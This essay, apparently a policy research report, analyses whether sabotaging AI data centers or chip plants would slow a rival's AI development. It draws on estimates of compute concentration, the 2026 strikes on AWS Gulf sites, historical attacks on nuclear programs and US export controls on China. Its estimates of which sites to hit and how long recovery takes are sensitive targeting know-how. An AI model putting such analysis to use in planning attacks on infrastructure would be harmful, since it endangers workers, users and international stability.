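Growth in AI compute may well slow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion in 2026, and the leading companies cannot keep increasing their compute fourfold each year for long without an economic transformation. If growth does slow, an attack would set AI development back for longer.

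### How much compute an attacker could destroy

Half the world's AI compute would be hard to destroy because it is spread across many sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44 percent of global AI compute. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites, with enough power capacity for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest have 28 percent of that capacity, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts.

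Multiplying the two percentages suggests that the five largest sites hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Destroying all five would set the global stock back by less than two months, and destroying 44 percent of global compute would set it back by less than eight months. These figures are rough because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its estimates for individual sites only about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

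A single company is much more exposed. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had as much computing power as 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Two data centers in Memphis held the equivalent of about 550,000. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more, with around half a million on one Amazon campus in Indiana. Destroying that campus might have eliminated close to half of Anthropic's computing power.

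The company could have replaced some of the lost compute by renting. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent, so replacing half of its compute would have taken 5 to 8 percent of the global total. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute, so a government determined to rescue a project would need only a few companies to cooperate.

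Borrowed chips may be spread over many sites, which would make them harder to use for a single large training run, and the customers who usually use them would have to go without. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute over the next few years, which would leave less for a rival damaged in an attack to borrow.

The number of chips destroyed is a poor guide to the setback when countries differ so much in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Losing it might still hurt China more than losing Colossus 2 would hurt the United States, if it held a larger share of the chips available to its country's leading developers.

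### How long rebuilding takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the building survived, repairs could be much faster. Epoch AI assumes by default that a new data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, so a gutted building might be running again in about five months if its owner could get the equipment.

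The chips might be the easy part of a data center to replace after an attack. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, contains about 1.5 million. At that rate, Broadcom alone could replace Colossus 2's computing power in about ten weeks, although its other customers would have to wait for their orders.

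If an attack spared the chips but cut power to half of them for six months, the setback in computing capacity would shrink from nine months to about five as new chips arrived, then disappear when the power returned. The research time lost during the outage would not be recovered. Harris and Harris described lead times of years for essential infrastructure, so damage to a substation could keep a data center idle longer than damage to the data center itself.

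Chip plants would probably take longest to replace, since building and equipping an advanced plant typically takes years. Hendrycks and Khoja thought a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If an attack halved chip production for three years and production then returned to its normal course, the setback would reach about eight months before the plants recovered and fall below three months a year later. If production stopped completely, the setback would grow by one month for each month the stoppage lasted.

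### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Construction times are a poor guide to how long rebuilding takes during a war. In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American military bases. AI progress did not cause the war, so it provoked the strikes at most in part.

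AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes direct hits on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to stop intruders, but these offer no protection against missiles.

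AWS divides each of its geographic regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers that can take over from one another after a local failure. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, which gives little protection against an attacker with many drones. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Iran's strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so backup plans that relied on another zone failed. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported outages in services including banking and payments. In April, a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline.

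AWS was slow to recover from Iran's strikes on its data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported during an uneasy truce that repairs would take months. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

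A few drones disabled a cloud region for more than half a year and permanently destroyed data that nobody had copied elsewhere. But the effect on Amazon as a whole was small. AP described the early disruption as localized and limited, and AWS has 39 regions. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon had committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. Nothing suggests that the strikes delayed any leading AI model.

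They do suggest that while the attacker can strike again, recovery will take longer than construction times indicate. An owner has little reason to install expensive equipment in a building that might not survive the next month. This problem would be worse in a conflict over AI, because the attacker's purpose would be to keep the data centers out of action.

The effect on where companies build AI data centers is still unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering building data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja expected heat and size to make this kind of hardening difficult. AWS has not announced a withdrawal. It said it remained committed to customers in both countries and was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE.

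### Software progress with fewer chips

AI also improves through better algorithms, which let the same chips train a better model or run more copies of an existing one. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. It also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If those rates continued, losing half of that capacity would set it back a little over five months, rather than the nine months implied by compute growth alone.

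Researchers have long debated whether a takeoff could run on software progress alone. AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and research would keep accelerating without new chips. The main objection is that testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The usual reply is that better researchers would choose their experiments well and learn more from small ones, and that each gain in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for the next experiment.

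AI companies have generally added chips and researchers at the same time, so past progress does not settle how much each contributes. Epoch AI (2025) wrote about the need for experiments. An obvious one would be to halve a research team's compute and see how much more slowly the team worked.

The setback depends heavily on how much software progress relies on compute. Suppose that an attack destroys half the stock of compute, chip production continues, and software would otherwise have improved at a steady pace. Suppose also that the speed of software progress, as a share of its normal speed, equals compute, as a share of its normal level, raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 0, software progress does not slow. If *b* is 1, it runs at half speed right after the attack, 80 percent of normal speed after one year and 92 percent after two. Over the whole recovery, the project loses about six and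 a half months of software progress. If *b* is 0.5, it loses about three and a half months.

New chips do not make up for this lost research. If hardware and software contribute equally to AI progress and *b* is 1, the overall setback two years after the attack is still about three months, compared with one month for the chips alone. The project could recover some of the loss by copying discoveries others made in the meantime.

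Automating AI research would probably push *b* toward 1. Destroying a data center would leave human researchers in place but remove the AI researchers that run on its chips, along with the equipment for experiments. AI is already doing more of the research. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

Attacks would be least effective against the kind of takeoff that would alarm rivals most, which weakens the damping argument. If software can improve rapidly with little compute, a takeoff could be very fast, and destroying some of the leader's data centers would do little to stop it. An attack would work better if progress needs a great deal of compute, but the takeoff would then be slower to begin with and rivals would have more time for other remedies. An attack that destroyed nearly all of a project's compute would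 be an exception, because even a software-driven takeoff needs chips.

### How a setback changes the lead

After an attack, the new lead equals the old lead plus the follower's setback minus the leader's. If the leader is eight months ahead and an attack sets it back six months, its lead falls to two months. If the attack sets the follower back six months instead, the lead grows to 14 months. If the two exchange attacks and each is set back six months, the lead stays at eight months.

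Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If an attack destroyed half of America's AI compute, chip production continued, and capability followed compute exactly, the United States would be set back nine months, putting it two months behind China at first. But it would regain the lead after about two and a half months and be four months ahead after a year. Because its lead would be brief, China might be tempted to use it quickly or to attack again.

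The lead also limits how much an attack can slow the frontier. If the leader is eight months ahead, a six-month setback to the leader delays the frontier by six months. A 12-month setback delays it by only eight, because the follower is then four months ahead. Companies within one country can be much closer together. On Epoch AI's index of general AI capability, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, so destroying OpenAI's compute alone would hardly slow the frontier.

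The limit is less strict if the follower has been relying on the leader's published or stolen discoveries, because the follower would then slow down too. Otherwise, an attacker who wanted a longer delay would have to hit every project near the frontier, including any in its own country. Destroying chip plants that supply both sides comes closest to doing that. If each side lost six months, frontier progress would be delayed by that long, and the follower would have more time but would still be eight months behind.

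## What attacks on nuclear programs did to them

No government is known to have bombed a rival's data centers to stop it from building more powerful AI. The closest historical evidence comes from nuclear programs, which states have bombed or sabotaged more than a dozen times since 1942. These cases are useful mainly because they show how the attacked states respond, which estimates of rebuilding time leave out.

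These attacks are hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Iraq had no nuclear weapon ten years after Israel bombed its reactor, but that counts in favor of the attack only if Iraq would otherwise have had one. Historians have to infer this from what the reactor could produce, what inspectors would have noticed and what Iraq's leaders had decided.

Whether an attack seems to have worked can also depend on when one looks. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of completing a bomb and would need ten years to do it. An attack delays the work by three years but makes the government more determined, which raises its chance of finishing to 60 percent. Eleven years after the attack, it looks like a success, because the chance that a bomb exists is zero, compared with 20 percent had there been no attack. Fourteen years after the attack, the chance is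 60 percent, compared with the same 20 percent.

Comparing attacked programs with others doesn't reliably show what the attacks did, because governments choose their targets. They tend to attack the programs that frighten them most, which may be unusually determined ones, and this makes attacks look less effective than they are. They also prefer to attack when they expect to succeed, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

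### When states attack, and how much delay they get

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the causes and consequences of attacks on nuclear programs. They collected every strike on a nuclear facility since 1941 that they could find, and the cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but decided against it. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarizes their results.

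States almost never attack a nuclear program unless they have already fought the country running it. They are also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state's program than a democracy's. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which covers the years up to 2000, found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Governments accepted substantial consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

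Some cases fit that last finding poorly. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that drew back. The United States decided against bombing Chinese facilities in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because it feared the military consequences. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials later mentioned that they had feared condemnation. Perhaps such consequences restrain a government only when it can tolerate the threat from the other country's nuclear program. Governments have been much more willing to consider such attacks than to carry them out.

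Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The two they count as peacetime attacks, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, modestly delayed the targets' programs. Wartime attacks achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. With only two peacetime cases, there is very little evidence that peacetime attacks work better.

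Allied attacks on the German nuclear program during the Second World War show how much effort a modest delay can take. The Allies believed that the program depended on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

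The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gave the least support for attacking it. This is a problem for MAIM, whose escalation ladder puts the most severe sabotage last, when an AI project may be much harder to stop.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war with each other. Israel did attack in 2025, but only after the two countries had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. The prediction failed, but the attack fits their theory that states are more likely to attack countries they have already fought. If past fighting and an authoritarian target also make attacks over AI more likely, an American attack on China would be more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States, since the two countries fought in Korea and only China is authoritarian.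 But a few attackers account for most of the cases, and other states may behave differently.

### Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a type that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives in 1979 while it was still in France, and Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980 with little effect. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

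Israel claimed that its 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor set Iraq's nuclear program back by at least a decade. As Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025), many Western officials came to agree, and Bill Clinton credited the raid with keeping Saddam from developing nuclear power.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He cites four estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced per year: 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (Iraq), 4 (France) and 8 (Israel). Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so the material for a first bomb would have taken between about eight months and five years if nobody had interfered.

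Somebody probably would have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium from its Osirak reactor. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. The Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times to divert enough plutonium for one weapon. The reactor would also have used suspicious amounts of fuel, and France could have stopped supplying it. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980, but some French technicians stayed throughout those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

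If Reiter is right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a covert weapons program. Saddam had wanted a bomb, but on her account no organization, staff or budget was devoted to building one, and Iraq's work toward a weapons option was drifting. Three months after the raid, Saddam established a secret program with all three.

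The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, was free by September 1981 and later ran the program. Reiter reports that Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The smaller figures need not contradict Braut-Hegghammer if most of the 400 were doing general nuclear research. The raid cannot explain all of this growth, because the Iranian revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade.

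Iraq also gave up on plutonium from Osirak and secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium. On Jafar's advice, it stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone while the new program continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repairs.

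The new program was badly run. Scientists were afraid to admit failure, so unproductive projects continued too long, and some of the enrichment technology it chose was outdated. The program made better progress after Saddam's son-in-law intervened in late 1987. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge (a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium) and plans for 1,000. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

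The opposing view is that the raid delayed Iraq's program just long enough. According to Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, it ensured that Saddam had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait and the United States went to war with him in 1991. Inspectors then dismantled his program. Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defense of the raid, argued that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Without the raid, Iraq might have spent the same resources on a secret plutonium reactor.

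Reiter answers that Iraq started designing such a reactor in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, but never got beyond theoretical studies. By 1991, its scientists also had not solved the problems of building a working weapon, most of which they would have faced with either material. He therefore thinks Iraq would not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

Tamsett's argument has some support from the other side of the debate. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, and calls its effects mixed. The official American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), dated the more secretive enrichment program to the mid-1980s and attributed it to both the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor. Saddam's commitment may therefore have grown more gradually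 than a decision in September 1981 suggests.

The raid probably delayed Iraq on one route to a bomb while making it much more likely to pursue another. Outsiders also lost sight of the work, and some nuclear facilities escaped American bombing in 1991 because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. The episode is a fairly strong example of amplification in the sense that the danger became greater and harder to attack, even if the bomb came no sooner. Even HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*, which defends such raids as a way to delay a bomb, concludes that Saddam would have had one if inspectors had not destroyed his program after the war. Those inspections came about because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have planned on.

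### Syria and Stuxnet

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet begun operating. Few governments condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more about them, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the program.

Syria is the best case for damping, but several things could explain why it did not try again. It had a single important facility and depended on foreign help to replace it. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's leaders to avoid retaliating. From 2011 they were also fighting a civil war. A government with more money and expertise, and no civil war, might have tried again.

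The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts believe the United States and Israel created, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges around the end of 2009. Replacing them took months, and the plant continued to produce enriched uranium.

Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that Stuxnet had at most temporarily slowed the growth of Iran's enrichment capacity. She thought it might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that Iran could then fix. Stuxnet did not start a war, which supports the view that states can use covert sabotage without much risk of escalation. But the case also suggests that sabotage mild enough to avoid a violent response may not cause a long delay.

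### Iran since June 2025

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program already is. She argued that a state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may find no willing supplier. A state partway to making its own bomb material may give up or rebuild. A state that already knows how to make the material can rebuild faster, and influential people at home will want to recover what they have invested. She named Iran as a state that an attack could push toward a bomb, because it could produce the material but its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build a weapon.

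Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In the first days of the war, the IAEA reported that Israel had destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the site's electrical substation. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* (2025), the agency had seen no sign before the war of a systematic program to build a nuclear weapon. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in November 2025 that the strikes had considerably delayed Iran's ability to acquire a nuclear weapon, but that a country with so much knowledge could rebuild.

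Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows where it is now. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. In September 2025, the IAEA said their work had been completely suspended after the attacks. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but the agency reported on November 13, 2026, that it still cannot verify the 60 percent stockpile or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

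On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and no inspector has ever seen the plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels where satellites have recorded vehicles moving. They don't know exactly where it is or whether it still works.

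Despite the setback, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit its nuclear sites again. The day before, PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the IAEA could not tell whether Iran had stopped all enrichment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026), argued that the first round of strikes had already largely neutralized the program, so the second targeted what remained of it, Iran's ability to rebuild, and increasingly Iran's conventional forces.

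If that is right, a large setback did not remove the motive for attack for even eight months, contrary to what the damping argument would predict. One possible reason is that the attackers could no longer confirm how little was left. Another is that they had other quarrels with Iran, and the nuclear program was the easiest justification to defend in public. The first explanation would apply to any AI project that outsiders could no longer monitor after an attack, while the second would apply only to rivals who wanted to fight anyway.

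Iran now treats inspection as a danger. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings, according to Bloomberg's account in The Business Times. In November 2026, Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. By then, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). The IAEA's board had also referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

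This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on both transparency and the threat of sabotage. A government may open its projects to inspectors to show that they are harmless. But once a rival has attacked sites that inspectors visited, the government has reason to fear that opening the rest would help the rival choose targets.

Nobody can yet say how much of its program Iran has rebuilt, or whether the strikes have brought a bomb closer. Iran has shown no sign of having a bomb, but the November 2026 report came only 17 months after the first strikes. At the same point after the raid on Osirak, an observer would have seen little to worry about in Iraq either.

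### Why some programs recovered

A country recovers from an attack more easily if it can replace what it lost without foreign help. Syria needed North Korea's help, and Iraq needed France to supply another reactor of the same kind. France never rebuilt Osirak, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit of the raid, since an attack can make suppliers wary of a program. But Iraq switched to technology that other suppliers would sell it, including centrifuge equipment from West Germany. Iran had its own experts and many facilities, so bombing could destroy its machines but not its ability to make more.

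The effect of an attack also depends on how committed the government already was to building a bomb. An attack can't make a fully committed government much more determined, so it mainly affects how long the program takes. Iraq was much less committed in 1981, so an attack could do much more to strengthen its resolve. Striking early is therefore a gamble, because defenses are weakest then but the attack may turn a vague ambition into a real program.

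The effect of an attack also depends on what happens afterward. Strikes in 1991 left parts of Iraq's program intact, and inspectors dismantled the rest because a defeated Iraq had to let them in. In Iran, the bombing ended most inspections, so the people who would have to verify any agreement left just as the delay began.

These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. Syria had little expertise, depended on one supplier, could stay quiet about the raid, and was soon in a civil war. Any one of these alone might have stopped it from rebuilding. Braut-Hegghammer offered her scale from beginners to advanced states only as a plausible hypothesis.

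### How far the comparison with AI holds

By these criteria, the leading AI programs look more like Iran's nuclear program than Syria's. Fuhrmann named six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to make much difference, and AI's computing power is spread over far more sites. The plants that make AI chips are more like the Norwegian heavy water plant, since there are few of them and everyone depends on them.

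An AI model is also easier to preserve through an attack than enriched uranium, because a company can copy its model's weights, while Iran could only hide its uranium. But a copied model still needs large numbers of chips to do much research, whereas uranium already enriched close to weapons grade needs relatively little further work.

AI companies also have customers, so they would have commercial reasons to rebuild after an attack whether or not their governments care about superintelligence. Iraq's program produced nothing that anyone would buy, so its survival depended on Saddam's willingness to pay for it, which the raid increased. An AI company would already have been trying as hard as it could before the attack, so any increase in commitment would have to come from its government.

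That increase might be largest in China. If Rendall and colleagues are right that its leaders are not yet racing, their position is somewhat like Saddam's before the raid, and an American attack could have the same effect on a far richer and more capable country.

But one of Saddam's motives would be weaker for either country if its AI projects were sabotaged. Saddam wanted a bomb to deter the next Israeli attack, and China and the United States already have nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The sabotaged country might therefore strengthen its defenses or threaten retaliation without deciding that it needed superintelligence to be safe. Its nuclear weapons would reassure its leaders less if they expected superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence, which MAIM's proponents fear and Fearon denies.

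Nuclear weapons also make the first attack less likely. According to Fuhrmann, some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969. Neither attack happened. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they came nowhere near it. No nuclear power has lost an important part of its nuclear program to an enemy attack, so there is no evidence of how one would respond. Iraq and Syria were raided, but they were too weak to do much about it.

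The United States faced something closer to the AI problem in the early 1960s, when China was approaching its first bomb. President Kennedy was deeply concerned, and his officials considered options from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons. They decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The bomb did not lead to war between the two countries, even though the commitment problem gave the United States a reason to act first. A single case cannot show that waiting is safe, and the bomb did not offer China the lasting dominance that some people expect from superintelligence.

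The most important difference between these cases and a fast AI takeoff may be time. Saddam's new program took most of a decade to become dangerous. If a takeoff lasted two years, a government that responded to an attack by starting a secret AI program from scratch might be too late to affect it, so a delay of a few months would matter more than it did in Iraq. But the immediate effects of an attack would also matter more. Iran, for example, stopped cooperating with inspectors within weeks. AI has no established inspectors to expel, so the equivalent would be the loss of publications, product launches and contacts between researchers.

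The role of suppliers may be the part of the nuclear experience that applies best to AI. Iraq could not replace Osirak once France refused to rebuild it, and Syria could not easily have built another reactor alone. China's AI industry also depends on foreign technology, especially the machines for making advanced chips. A government can withhold these machines without a military attack, and the United States has been trying to do so since 2022.

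## What export controls did to Chinese AI development

In October 2022, the US government stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. It did so partly because it feared what China's armed forces could do with AI, so the controls are at least partly a shock provoked by AI progress. Four years later, some of their effects are visible in how fast Chinese AI develops, how openly developers work and how much the state is involved.

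The controls were never a complete embargo. Nvidia at first sold China weaker versions of its chips, and when the US government tightened the rules in October 2023, it designed an even weaker one, the H20. President Trump later approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed such sales case by case and attached six conditions, including shipment caps and independent laboratory reviews. The news site Forkast judges that these terms make it commercially unworkable for Nvidia to sell its most advanced hardware in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

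China's own policy explains part of that figure. Chinese chip companies are under pressure to meet as much as 80 percent of domestic demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects Beijing to keep American chips out of critical infrastructure so that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers have customers. Some of the chips China lacks may therefore be ones that Beijing refused in order to become self-reliant, rather than ones that Washington withheld.

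### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If computing power grows 2.5-fold per year, this sevenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth.

Chinese factories are far from closing that gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and each is much more powerful. Huawei's output equals 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

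The worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough HBM, much of a chip's processing power goes unused. Huawei coped for a time by using foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled. About a third of its 2026 chips still depend on foreign HBM, half use slower memory that China can make in quantity, and only one in six uses Chinese HBM.

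Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as all the usable Chinese supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Because the controls cut off new supplies but left China with its existing chips, their effect grows over time. Stockpiles delayed that effect further, so 2024 or 2025 would have been too early to judge the controls.

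Processors are a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. The report's baseline forecast was that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC packs only half as many transistors into the same area as its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that difference to last through 2030.

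Chinese developers have felt the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. SemiAnalysis links a delay in DeepSeek's next model to the company's use of Huawei hardware. Such complaints call for some caution, because a shortage also makes a company's results look more impressive. Other companies say they are managing well. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

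### Doing more with less

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had built for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage communication with the others. They also designed the model to use only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given word, which greatly reduces computation.

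Tencent also managed with weaker chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how the company ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, which the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell. The paper concludes that efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

Estimates of training computation show how large these gains are. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about an eighth as much computation as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released ten months earlier. V3.2 still scores higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability, at 146 compared with 142.

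It's harder to say how much of this the controls caused. OpenAI, which faced no chip controls, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That model scored 141 and used slightly more computation than DeepSeek's. Evidently, a company with plenty of chips also has reasons to make models that use little computation. DeepSeek's model scored higher with a similar amount, but DeepSeek had four more months to learn from everyone else's work.

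American companies can also adopt efficient methods that DeepSeek publishes and use them on many more chips. If they do, the controls might have sped up AI progress everywhere without bringing China closer to the frontier.

### What the patent studies measure

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) tests more formally how American restrictions changed innovation. It uses patent applications, grouped by technology field, to compare fields that the restrictions targeted with fields they did not, before and after the policy took effect. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that the two groups share.

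Patent applications in China by Americans fell by 12 to 40 percent in the targeted fields, relative to other fields. Applications there by Chinese inventors and other foreigners did not fall significantly, but Chinese companies seem to have applied for fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that companies focused on the American market had less reason to innovate once that market shrank.

This is some evidence that the restrictions separated the two countries' technology, but little evidence about whether affected Chinese companies became more inventive. A company files patents where it expects to sell or to face competitors, so it may file less abroad while inventing just as much. Because the study compares fields, it also cannot distinguish a company that lost its chip supply from another in the same field that lost nothing. The restrictions it covers go well beyond AI chips.

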